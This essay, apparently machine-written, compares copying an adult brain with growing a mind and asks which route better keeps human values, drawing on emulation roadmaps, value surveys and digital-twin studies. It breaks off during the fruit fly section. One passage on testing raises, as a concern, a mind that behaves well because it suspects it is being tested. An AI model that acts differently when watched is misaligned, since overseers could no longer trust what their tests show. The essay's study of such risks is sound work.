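# Copying an Adult Brain or Growing a New Mind: Which Route to Human-Like AI Keeps Human Values

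## The two routes and where the comparison comes from

Researchers have proposed two ways to build an artificial mind that resembles a human one. In the snapshot route, engineers record the state of a particular adult's brain and run a model of it on a computer. In the developmental route, they recreate the process that makes an adult mind, starting from something like an embryo, an infant or an untrained learning program and letting it develop. Nobody has yet copied a human brain into a computer or grown one there.

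People who compare the two routes usually want to know which would leave the new mind with human values, as well as which would work first. Here, a mind's values are the things it cares about for their own sake and how it weighs them, as shown by its choices and considered judgements. A copied adult would already have human values if the copy were good enough. A mind that develops would have to acquire them, so its builders would need to know or guess which parts of a human childhood produce them.

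### Turing's child machine

The developmental route goes back at least to the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), who asked in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* how anyone might program a computer to pass for a human in written conversation. He first estimated the work needed to write the adult mind by hand. He guessed that the task needed no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, and he put his own output at a thousand digits of program a day. At that pace, sixty people could finish in fifty years (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10⁹) if they threw nothing away, but he wanted a quicker method.

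Turing's alternative came from considering three things that shape an adult mind: its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If that is right, the child's mind is easy to program, and teaching it takes about as much work as teaching a human child. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. This process would imitate evolution at a faster pace, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection.

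Turing's argument was not about values. He wanted to save programming labour, and he judged success by conversation. His comparison of a child's brain to a notebook is a problem for anyone who wants to use his plan to build a mind with human values. If a newborn's brain accepts whatever is written in it, a good education gives it good values, and the builder can more or less ignore the initial state. But if a newborn's brain already has a lot of mechanism that affects what it will care about, the same education could produce something quite different in a machine without that mechanism. Turing hoped that a child's brain has little mechanism but gave no evidence for this, and he allowed that one might instead build in a complete system of logical inference from the start. He also noted that the machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, even while predicting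 its behaviour fairly well, which is uncomfortable for a teacher who cares about the machine's values as well as its answers.

### Scanning an adult brain

The snapshot route doesn't need to repeat a person's history, because the adult brain already holds the result of whatever birth, schooling and accident each contributed. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out the standard version of the plan, which is to scan a particular brain's structure in detail and build a whole brain emulation, a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

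An emulation would reproduce the brain's parts. A neuron is a nerve cell that signals with brief electrical pulses. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron acts on another, usually by releasing a chemical. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. It leaves out a good deal, including neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how whole circuits respond without changing the wiring. *Frontier Approaches to Whole Brain Emulation (WBE)* (2025) gives the example of a worm that switches from looking for food to resting. Plasticity is the change in connections and cells by which a brain learns, and an emulation without it could not learn anything new.

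The word "emulation" is stricter than "simulation". Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system by its state x(t), which changes under a rule f as inputs I arrive, and which produces outputs O through a second rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with rules F and G, simulates this one if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original only if F is the same rule as f when the states of the two systems are matched one to one. Even simulation, the weaker standard, is too strict for a brain if taken literally, because brains very probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until the two histories diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated person might then sometimes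 choose differently from the original, but only in ways the original might also have chosen.

An example from a later survey of the field shows why the distinction matters for values. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) imagine a large language model (a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it) trained on somebody's diary. The model would reproduce the diarist's style and stated views. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report having none. The diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the diarist's brain. It presumably also contains too little to specify what the diarist cared about, so a model could repeat every opinion in the diary and still choose differently from the diarist in a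 new situation.

Sandberg and Bostrom also hypothesize that emulating a brain does not require understanding it as a whole. It would be enough to have a database of all the necessary low-level detail and the local rules by which the parts change from moment to moment. If they are right, someone could copy a kind person without knowing where in the brain kindness comes from. That possibility explains much of the route's appeal. But much depends on which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed that question among the field's unsolved problems.

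### Three ways to recreate development

The developmental route comes in three forms, and they differ in what they take as given.

Growing a mind from the genome requires the fewest inputs, only human DNA and the chemistry that acts on it. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a forum post whose writer disclaims any expertise, proposes using chemistry simulations to build models of proteins, then of the structures inside cells, and then of whole cells. At each level, the builders would fit the simulation to laboratory data and train a model that needs less computation to imitate it. The simulated cells would finally divide, move and connect as they do in an embryo. The neurons would wire themselves up, so no adult would need to be scanned. The post's main argument is that a useful emulation has to learn, so its builders must already model how neurons form and prune connections, and going back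 to the beginning "might not be that much harder". That seems optimistic, because an embryo has to make its neurons, move them into place and grow long connections between distant regions, and an adult brain does very little of this. Even a complete success would produce a newborn, which is what Turing called the initial state of the mind, and somebody would still have to provide the education and other experience.

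Upbringing with a body and caregivers starts later, with an existing robotic or simulated learner, and gives it a childhood. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in a column for the Association for Psychological Science, proposes that anyone wondering how to make a robot want what humans want should look at the parents, grandparents and preschool teachers who raise children. How well this works depends on what is in the learner to begin with. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees from birth in loving human homes, often with gruesome results. He would install human-like social instincts before the childhood begins.

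Ordered training has the loosest connection to biology. It starts from an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths change during training. Nobody claims that these units match any person's neurons. The builder takes the network and its learning method as given and chooses what it learns from and in what order. This order is called a curriculum, and it might put children's stories before law reports. Large language models already go through a coarse version. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of mostly human writing, and it picks up much of how people talk and reason. In fine-tuning, developers train it further with chosen examples or feedback to get the behaviour they want. Ordered training is the only one of the three forms that anyone can carry out at scale today.

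Fine-tuning often relies on reinforcement learning, and Turing had already described the principle. His machine was to become less likely to repeat whatever came shortly before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever led up to a reward signal. A reward function is the rule that sets how much reward each outcome brings. Turing also saw that a pupil with no other source of information can learn only as much as the number of rewards and punishments allows. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. He therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, especially language. Pretraining on text is roughly such a channel, though Turing had nothing like it in mind.

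The brain's counterpart of a reward function is its set of innate drives, the circuits that make some situations rewarding or aversive before any learning. Social instincts are the innate drives that concern other people, such as those behind compassion and the wish for approval. Learned values are what a mind comes to care about as experience acts on its drives. They can end up very different from the drives, so copying the drives exactly does not specify the values an adult will have. For example, a small child who likes being praised may become an adult who keeps a promise that nobody else will ever hear about.

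### O'Callahan's comparison

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers drew part of the contrast before anyone had explicitly compared the two routes. He expected emulations to share the basic values of the people they came from, though lesser values might shift with circumstances. An emulation that wants to survive, as its original did, may come to rate the interests of emulations more highly than other people do. Emulations would also inherit human failings, but Chalmers thought people at least understand those. He thought the makers of a machine that learns would have no direct control over its final state and could influence it only through the initial state, the learning algorithm and the course of the learning. However, Chalmers was contrasting human-based systems with non-human ones, and a human brain that grows up inside a computer does not fit neatly into either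 category.

Software engineer Robert O'Callahan's short blog post *A Tip For The Surivial Of Humanity* (2013) treats that case separately. It assumes that computers will one day be able to behave just like a human brain, and ranks three ways of getting there by their danger to humanity.

O'Callahan considered copying an existing person by far the safest option. "We will know roughly what we're going to get", he wrote, and the makers could pick someone especially virtuous. He admitted that the copying would lose something, but people with severe disabilities cope with losing senses or movement without going mad, and he was confident that a benevolent, thoughtful person would remain so after the transfer. He thought it riskier to emulate a human brain and let it learn from infancy. The result would probably be more human than a wholly new design, but it is hard to say what kind of person would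 emerge, partly because the child would grow up in surroundings very unlike those anyone would choose for a child. He considered a new design not based on the brain the most dangerous. He expected its early versions to serve narrow military or corporate goals, and he feared that a bug could make it pursue one of them at humanity's expense.

The disability argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who goes blind or becomes paralysed below the neck loses input or output, while the brain that holds their character may be untouched. A lossy scan damages the brain's own contents, so it is better compared to brain injury, which sometimes does change what a person cares about. Nick Bostrom similarly argued in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that a good enough emulation could keep all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality, but that cruder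 methods would probably come first and produce a distorted, only roughly human mind. A mind that is partly like a human's is not necessarily of middling risk either. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, draws expected safety against likeness to the brain as a J-shaped curve, with its low point at partial likeness.

O'Callahan granted that copying an adult "may be a lot harder than bootstrapping from infancy". He has been right so far that copying is hard. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method had recorded every pulse of nearly every neuron in any animal's brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost of a human connectome at $100 billion, with a projected cost of around $1 per neuron in 2030. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but simulating it was still an open problem in 2025.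 Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* (2025) reports that a researcher who set out to do it wrote in 2011 of being "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020.

Whether starting from infancy is easier is less clear, because O'Callahan does not say where the infant brain would come from. A newborn already has roughly as many neurons as an adult. Scanning them would bring back most of the difficulty of scanning an adult brain, and growing them from the genome would replace it with other difficulties. Starting from infancy saves a lot of work only if the starting state is simple, as Turing assumed when he compared a child's brain to a notebook.

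### Where adult values might lie

The ranking therefore depends on whether adults' values lie in the finished state of the brain, in its inborn machinery, in experience, or in a combination of these.

An adult brain must in one sense already hold a person's values, since adults wake up each morning caring about much the same things without going through childhood again. For the snapshot route, which copies that brain, it is still unknown whether a scan can capture the parts that matter and whether the values would last once the copied mind began a very different life.

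A builder taking the developmental route needs to know how much of human values comes from inborn machinery and how much from experience. If nearly all of it were inborn, children with the same genes would come to care about much the same things even in very different homes, and growing a brain from the genome would be most of the job. If nearly all of it came from experience, a machine without human drives could learn human values from the right books and teachers in the right order, with no need to simulate cells. If both matter, the builder has to get the drives and the experience right and understand how they interact. Even then, the result would be a new individual, because nobody can replay an existing adult's whole childhood. The developmental route can therefore aim at most for a mind somewhere within the human range, while a scan could in principle reproduce one particular person.

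## How to tell whether a mind has kept human values

A copied brain should keep one person's values, while a grown mind need only have values within the human range, so the two need different tests of success. A mind can pass either test and fail the other. A perfect copy of a man who enjoys hurting people would match him on every question, but if the human range covers only 999 people out of a thousand and he is the thousandth, the copy falls outside it. An ordinary, decent stranger falls well inside the range but would be a poor copy of nearly anyone. A tester could widen the range to include every human who ever lived, but then copies of the cruel man and of any tyrant would pass. Where to set the boundary is a moral question, so survey data can't settle it. A machine that faithfully imitates human behaviour will also imitate cheating, and Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) point out in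 *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that people do not themselves want all the values they observe in others.

### Measuring what somebody cares about

Many psychologists measure values with questionnaires by Shalom Schwartz. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) distinguishes ten basic values, including power, security, benevolence (concern for the people one deals with often) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). In one questionnaire, people rate items such as social justice as guiding principles in their lives. In another, they read a description of a person, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and rate how much that person is like them. Some respondents rate nearly everything as important, so researchers correct for each respondent's average rating to study the order of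 that person's priorities.

People can claim on a questionnaire to hold values they don't hold. Schwartz replies that the scores relate as expected to voting, choice of university subject and cooperation, and that in Finland and Israel people who tended to present themselves favourably did not rate values as more important. This is decent evidence about groups of people, but much weaker evidence about a machine whose training text included the questionnaire and decades of research on it. The questionnaires also deliberately leave out context, and Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, accepts that someone's priorities in a given situation may differ from their general ones.

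Moral dilemmas put values into conflict in a particular case. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked which of two hypothetical patients should get the only kidney, when the patients differed in such things as years of life to be gained and number of dependants. Wording can also affect judgements, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that earlier studies compared different people, so those studies leave it unclear how much a change of wording affects any one person's judgement. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) compared ten language models' judgements of single acts with their judgements of people described by two such acts. The single-act judgements explained 73% of the variation in how the models judged the people, but an extreme act counted for more than simple addition predicted.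 A copy could therefore agree with its original about every act on a list and still disagree about a person who had done two of them.

Choices with real stakes avoid some of this. In the dictator game, for example, a participant receives money and decides how much to give to somebody else, and the experimenter pays out accordingly. But the sums are usually small, and a generous choice may come from concern for the other player or for one's reputation. In games where the other player also acts, a choice depends partly on what the participant expects that player to do. An emulation without a body or a bank account may also not care about ten dollars, so the tester would have to find something it does want.

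### How well people match themselves

People do not always give the same answers, which limits how closely anyone should expect a copy to match them. Researchers usually report stability as a correlation coefficient, r. It is 1 if everyone's score keeps the same position relative to the others the second time, and 0 if the first scores do not help predict the second. Because r measures relative position, it would not fall if everyone's score rose by the same amount.

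When students took Schwartz's portrait questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, the test-retest coefficients for its ten values ranged from 0.66 for self-direction to 0.88 for security. In another group, retested after six weeks, they ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, retested 2,875 Australian adults after two years, using forced choices between 20 narrower values. The coefficients for values averaged 0.55 and ranged from 0.42 to 0.75, while those for personality traits averaged 0.75. The two-year figure for values reflects both real change and careless or uncertain answers. Subtracting one study's coefficients from the other's can't separate the two, because the questionnaires differ.

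Lake and colleagues also found that people's important values are much steadier than their unimportant ones. For the value of having power through wealth, the coefficient was 0.92 around the 80th percentile of importance and 0.25 around the 20th. A disagreement between a copy and its original is therefore more worrying when it concerns something the original ranks near the top. If it concerns something he ranks near the bottom, he might well have answered differently himself at another time.

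Values change more over decades. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed two German panels for 18 and 26 years and found that all the broad groups of values changed up to about age 40. Concern for others and attachment to order and tradition grew with age, while interest in success and power declined. Illness and drugs can change values faster than aging does.

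Answers to moral dilemmas are no steadier. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Each was about sacrificing one person to save five. The average test-retest coefficient was 0.66. Participants changed 49% of their ratings on a seven-point scale, and in 14% of cases they switched between "should" and "should not". Boerstler and colleagues repeated cases about who should get a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people departed from their usual choice roughly 10 to 18% of the time.

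A tester who compared a new copy's answers with those its original gave two years earlier would mistake two years of ordinary change for an effect of copying. The tester should therefore question the original a second time, after about the same interval as the one between its first answers and the copy's.

### A fidelity score

A simple score can take both the original's inconsistency and the similarity between strangers into account:

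F = (a_copy − a_base) / (a_self − a_base)

Here a_copy is the share of the copy's answers that match the original's, a_self is the share of his own answers that the original repeats when asked again, and a_base is the share of the original's answers that an average stranger would match. A copy scores 0 if it matches the original only as well as a stranger would, and 1 if it matches him as well as he matches himself.

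Suppose the original agrees with himself on 80% of questions, the copy agrees with him on 72%, and a stranger agrees with him on 60%. Then F = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. Dividing 72 by 80 would give the copy a higher score, 90%, but the same method would give the stranger 75%.

Only questions that people disagree on can distinguish a copy from a stranger. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' easy cases, over 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and participants were just as consistent with themselves. The difference between a_self and a_base is then close to zero, so F is meaningless. In a harder case that split answers 63 to 37, two randomly chosen participants would agree about 53% of the time, while participants made their own usual choice about 86% of the time. For a grown mind the easy case is more useful, because a mind that chose the patient whom almost no human chose would give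 its builder some reason to worry.

The result also depends on the baseline. If 70% of people answer yes to a question and 30% answer no, two strangers agree 58% of the time, but someone who always predicts the most common answer is right 70% of the time. The original's identical twin could serve as an even harder baseline.

F can also rise above 1. Someone who answers yes to a question nine times out of ten will match his own earlier answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a program that always says yes will match him 90% of the time. A faithful copy would vary its answers as he does, so it should not be expected to match him more often than he matches himself. A more serious problem is that F is an average. A copy that had lost its original's compassion but kept everything else might score 0.95 on a long questionnaire with only a few questions about other people's suffering.

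### Distance from the human distribution

For a grown mind, the tester needs a large sample of people who have answered the same questions. Each person's value scores form a point x, the sample has a mean μ, and a matrix Σ records how much each value varies and how the values vary together. The Mahalanobis distance D, a standard statistical measure, shows how unusual a combination of scores is:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

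The tester calculates D for the grown mind and for everyone in the sample. The mind fails if its D is larger than that of, say, 99.9% of people.

Checking each value separately would miss unusual and perhaps worrying combinations, such as a strong desire for power with strong concern for everyone's welfare (universalism). People who care a lot about power tend to care less about universalism. Schwartz reports a correlation of −0.43 between one questionnaire's score for power and another's for universalism. This example assumes a correlation of −0.5 for simplicity and measures each value in standard deviations from the human average. A mind at +2 on power and −2 on universalism has a D² (squared Mahalanobis distance) of 5.3, and if scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 14 is at least that unusual. A mind at +2 on both has a D² of 16, which only about one person in 3,000 reaches,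 although neither score is strange alone.

If the builder grows many minds, the tester should also compare the spread of their values with that of humans. A thousand identical moderates could each pass individually, but as a group they would lack the range of human values. One measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all possible answers, of the absolute differences between the share of minds and the share of humans giving each answer. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a distance of about 0.06 for a language model on kinds of opinion survey that were in its training data. Nobody had interviewed individuals for the model to imitate, so a close match to a population doesn't require a good copy of anyone in it.

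### Language-model replicas of individual people

Nobody can yet give these tests to an emulated person. The nearest thing is a language model told to answer as a particular person, which researchers often call a digital twin. It works from what the person has said about themselves, as in the earlier diary example, and contains nothing from their brain. But the person is alive and willing to answer again, so researchers can measure most of what goes into the fidelity score.

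Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) were the first to do this on a large scale, in a paper originally titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, twice, two weeks apart. The 2024 version became known for its finding that replicas based on the interviews matched participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. As the worked example showed, that kind of percentage makes a replica look more accurate than it is.

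The November 2026 revision, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives enough detail to calculate F. The table uses the sample's most common answer as the baseline.

| Source of the answers | Matching answers | Share of self-agreement | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0 |
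| Replica from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 0.05 |
| Replica from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.50 |
| Replica from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 0.67 |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 1 |

A smaller model reached 75.2%, or an F of 0.79, after further training that included other participants' answers to the same questions. These results are respectable, but F here does not measure only values, because the survey also covers people's circumstances. For example, a model can predict that somebody has no supervisor at work from the fact that they are a full-time student. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but they estimate that the transcripts still contain the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions.

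The replicas did much worse at predicting choices in five economic games played for real money. Replicas built from interviews and surveys had a mean error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own retest error was 0.21. Using errors instead of matches in the formula gives an F of about −0.14, which is close to zero. Two hours of interviews plus survey answers helped the model predict people's opinions fairly well, but not how they would divide money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how those values turn into behaviour under different incentives.

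Other researchers have tested replicas on less familiar questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public set of answers from 2,058 Americans to some 500 questions, some of which were asked twice to measure how often people agreed with themselves. Early replicas built from it were 72% accurate, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, but that test had no baseline from demographic facts alone. Peng, Gui and colleagues added this baseline in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article, and compared each person's answers with their replica's. Accuracy, measured here as closeness on the answer scale, was 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for a model with no personal information, 0.746 for one with only demographic facts, and 0.748 for the full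 replicas. The difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from chance.

If participants would have matched themselves about as well as in the original data (roughly 0.82), the full replicas' F is about 0.17 relative to the model with no personal information and about 0.03 relative to the model with demographic facts. The correlation between replicas and their originals was somewhat more encouraging, at 0.20 compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone. The information beyond demographics helped a little in ranking people against one another but hardly helped in predicting each person's actual answers. The replicas were also too alike, varying less than the humans on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

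Park and colleagues found a similar lack of individuality in replicas built from demographic facts, but not in their most detailed replicas, which agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The questions are a likelier reason for the different results than the models. Park and colleagues' most detailed replicas had seen each person's answers to other parts of the same survey, while many of the new studies asked about things unlike anything in the replicas' information. The two teams also used different models and different information, but accuracy stayed modest when Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

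### New power and new circumstances

A copied or grown mind could face situations that differ from its test questions much more than a new survey does. It might think faster than any human, make copies of itself, or control money and machinery that no individual has controlled before.

An F of 1 on familiar questions is compatible with quite different values, because different values can lead to the same behaviour under familiar conditions. For example, one bookkeeper may never have stolen because she cares about honesty, and another because she expects the auditors to catch her. They give the same answers to a questionnaire and behave identically as long as the audits continue, so no number of further tests under those conditions would tell them apart. They might behave very differently if each were in charge of the auditors.

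Replicas have already shown something like this. People tend to stay with a preselected option. Peng and colleagues found that replicas showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one testing the same thing. The model had probably read about the classic experiment, and so matched people there without having whatever makes them behave that way. Kim and colleagues give an example from robotics, a wheelchair that learned to move politely by watching pedestrians keep to the right. They suggest it would have become a "demon wheelchair" if it had learned from the jostling on a crowded New York street.

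Testers can learn more by varying the stakes, letting the mind believe that no one is watching, and increasing its powers in small steps than by repeating familiar questions. But if a copy gains powers the original person never had, testers can't compare its behavior with his. He can say what he would do with control of an army, but he may be wrong even if he is sincere. A mind that suspects a test may also behave well for that reason.

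The builder of a snapshot has one other source of evidence, the mechanism itself. If the scan really captured the original person's neurons and the rules by which they change, the copy should respond to a new situation much as he would have. This is better evidence than any set of matching answers, but it is evidence only that the copy resembles him. If that much power would have corrupted him, it would also corrupt a perfect copy.

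## Copying an adult brain: what a scan must capture

Nobody yet knows how detailed a brain scan must be for the copy to react as the original would. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail for modelling a brain. The three coarsest cover abstract modules, brain regions and populations of neurons. Level 4 covers individual neurons that fire pulses and the changing state of their synapses. Level 5 adds each neuron's electrical properties, including its ion channels (pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane), and the influence of neuromodulators. Level 6 adds the concentrations of signalling chemicals and other small molecules in each part of the cell. The remaining levels go down through proteins and single molecules to quantum physics.

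The plan assumes that below some level, finer details stop mattering individually. A computer has such a level, since a programmer can predict what a program will do from its ones and zeros without following the electric currents in the chip. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulating the brain is not feasible if it has no such level. Most of the experts at their 2007 workshop expected to find one between levels 4 and 6. John Fiala, who proposed the original version of the scale, thought a model needed at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything the cells' chemistry contributes. Others thought capturing what is specific to one person's brain required at least level 5. This disagreement matters for values because neuromodulation first enters the model at level 5.

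In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues proposed that a "minimal brain emulation" must include verified synaptic connections, neurons divided into compartments, connections that grow and disappear, several neuromodulator systems that affect one another, and nearly the whole body. A model with all of these features would still be only a candidate, and its builders would have to measure its accuracy.

The 2008 roadmap also distinguishes a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of typical human behaviour and learning, from an individual emulation, whose activity is more like the original brain's than any other brain's is. The individual emulation should keep most of the person's memories and skills. The roadmap does not list values among the things to be kept, and a copy could resemble its original more than anyone else does and still have noticeably different priorities.

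### Where a value would be in the brain

A woman who can't bear to see an animal hurt probably stores what she has learned about dogs, pain and farms mostly in the strengths of synapses in her cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Her distress also depends on innate drives. Many of the circuits for these drives are in the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep brain regions that also help regulate hunger, sleep and breathing. How these circuits respond to a signalling chemical depends partly on the number and type of their receptors, the proteins the chemical attaches to. Her hormone and neuromodulator levels vary over the day, and signals from her body, such as nausea or a racing heart, may make the sight feel worse.

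The effect of a fault in the copy would depend on where it was. If the copy had lost the relevant synapses in the cortex, it might not understand what was happening to the animal. If the cortex was right but the brainstem had the wrong receptors, the copy might understand but not care. It might still answer a questionnaire about animal welfare as the woman would, at least for a while, because it would remember her views.

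### Preserving and imaging the tissue

The procedure that Zanichelli and colleagues describe begins with recordings of the living brain's activity, which the builders will need later to set up and check the model. After death, technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses.

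This stops all electrical activity, so the scan loses whatever the person was thinking. It may also lose neuromodulators that were drifting between cells. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the copy to have amnesia for the time just before the scan, but they consider it very unlikely that an emulation needs the lost activity. People have remained themselves after comas, and after near-drowning in cold water that temporarily stopped their brain activity.

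Those recoveries are good evidence that lasting values don't depend on uninterrupted electrical activity, but weaker evidence about chemistry. A patient who recovers from near-drowning still has her own glands and brainstem, which can bring her hormones and neuromodulators back to their usual levels. The builders of an emulation have to choose starting levels and supply something that regulates them. If they scan a brain right after a long illness, any chemistry they manage to record may be that of a dying person.

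The workshop thought that imaging a whole human brain would take a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). Some damage or lost slices seem inevitable in a job this large. The same amount of damage would probably matter more in the hypothalamus, where a small cluster of cells can serve a whole drive, than in a large area of cortex.

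By 2025, the largest piece of human brain imaged at this level of detail was about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers had densely reconstructed a cubic millimetre of mouse brain and were aiming for ten, which would be 2 to 3% of the brain. Both samples came from the cortex, so they give little idea of how well the methods would work on the regions that contain most of the machinery for innate drives.

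### Tracing the wiring

Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In the human sample, they had fully corrected only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have cut some important error rates in this step by a factor of ten or more.

Some of the remaining errors will be more serious than others. Some brainstem neurons that release dopamine or serotonin, two neuromodulators involved in motivation and mood, have branches that spread through large parts of the brain. If the software loses track of such a branch near its root, the model could lose thousands of release sites. A similar mistake in a small, locally connected cortical neuron would remove far fewer. It would therefore make sense for proofreaders to check the widely branching neurons first.

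### Giving each cell and synapse its properties

A working model would need more than a perfect wiring diagram. Electron microscope images show little about which chemicals a neuron releases, which receptors receive them, or which ion channels the cell has. Those properties help determine how strong a connection is and how easily a neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues call working out function from structure an unsolved challenge. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the 2007 workshop, had similarly complained in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) that the workshop's paper dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and did not explain how to work out what an unknown system does.

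The worm *C. elegans* is a good test of how far wiring predicts function, because its connectome is the most mature of any animal's. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) altered worms so that they could activate neurons one at a time with light, and recorded how the other neurons responded. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,314 of those pairs, the response was reliable enough to pass a strict statistical test.

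They then ran the same experiment in a simulation based on the connectome. Pairs with a stronger predicted response tended to have a stronger real one, but the predictions were less accurate overall than giving every pair the average response (R² was below zero). When the team let a fitting procedure choose the best strength and sign (exciting or inhibiting) for every connection, the fit improved but was still poor.

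The measured signals differed from the wiring partly because neurons also communicate without synapses. They release neuropeptides, small chains of amino acids, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in mutant worms that largely lack this kind of release, and the mutants' signals matched the wiring somewhat better than those of normal worms. In 53 pairs of neurons, a signal that passed reliably in normal worms was absent in the mutants. The team considers 53 a minimum, because many other pairs probably use both synapses and neuropeptides.

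These worms were immobilised, and a worm is so small that a drifting molecule doesn't have far to go. Randi and colleagues accept that such signals may be slower or weaker in a mammal's much larger brain. But mammals also use neuropeptides widely, and one of them, oxytocin, affects social bonding in several species. A builder therefore can't safely assume that the wiring diagram includes every route by which social instincts work.

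In a theoretical study, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) examined pairs of artificial networks with identical wiring. Beiran explains in the talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* that a "teacher" network stands in for the real brain, and a "student" network with different cell and synapse properties learns to reproduce its activity. The shared wiring often did not determine the networks' activity, even when both performed the same task.

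A single neuron that excites itself shows how this can happen. Suppose its activity is multiplied at each step by w, which depends on the strength of the synapse and how excitable the cell is. If w is 0.9, a burst of activity falls to 12% of its original size after 20 steps. If w is 1.1, it grows almost sevenfold. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. If a loop like this helped to keep somebody angry, a small error in w could make a person who normally gets over insults quickly stay angry forever.

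Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also found that recording a small subset of neurons was enough to remove the ambiguity in their networks, and the theory helps to choose which neurons to record. This is encouraging for worms and flies. But a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so even a small subset could be far more than surgeons can reach, and surgeons have little reason to put electrodes in a healthy person's hypothalamus.

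Knowing what a circuit is for can partly make up for missing recordings. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model network built from the wiring of the fly's motion-vision pathway and trained to detect motion. The model predicted the activity of real neurons. This method depends on already knowing the circuit's function, and nobody can state the function of a person's conscience precisely enough to train a network on it. A description that precise would already contain most of what the scan was supposed to provide.

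### How well the fruit fly's wiring predicts its feeding

The best-known success for wiring alone is also in the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models 127,400 neurons, all following the same rule, leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, and the neuron's predicted transmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. The model's only adjustable number is the effect of a single synapse.

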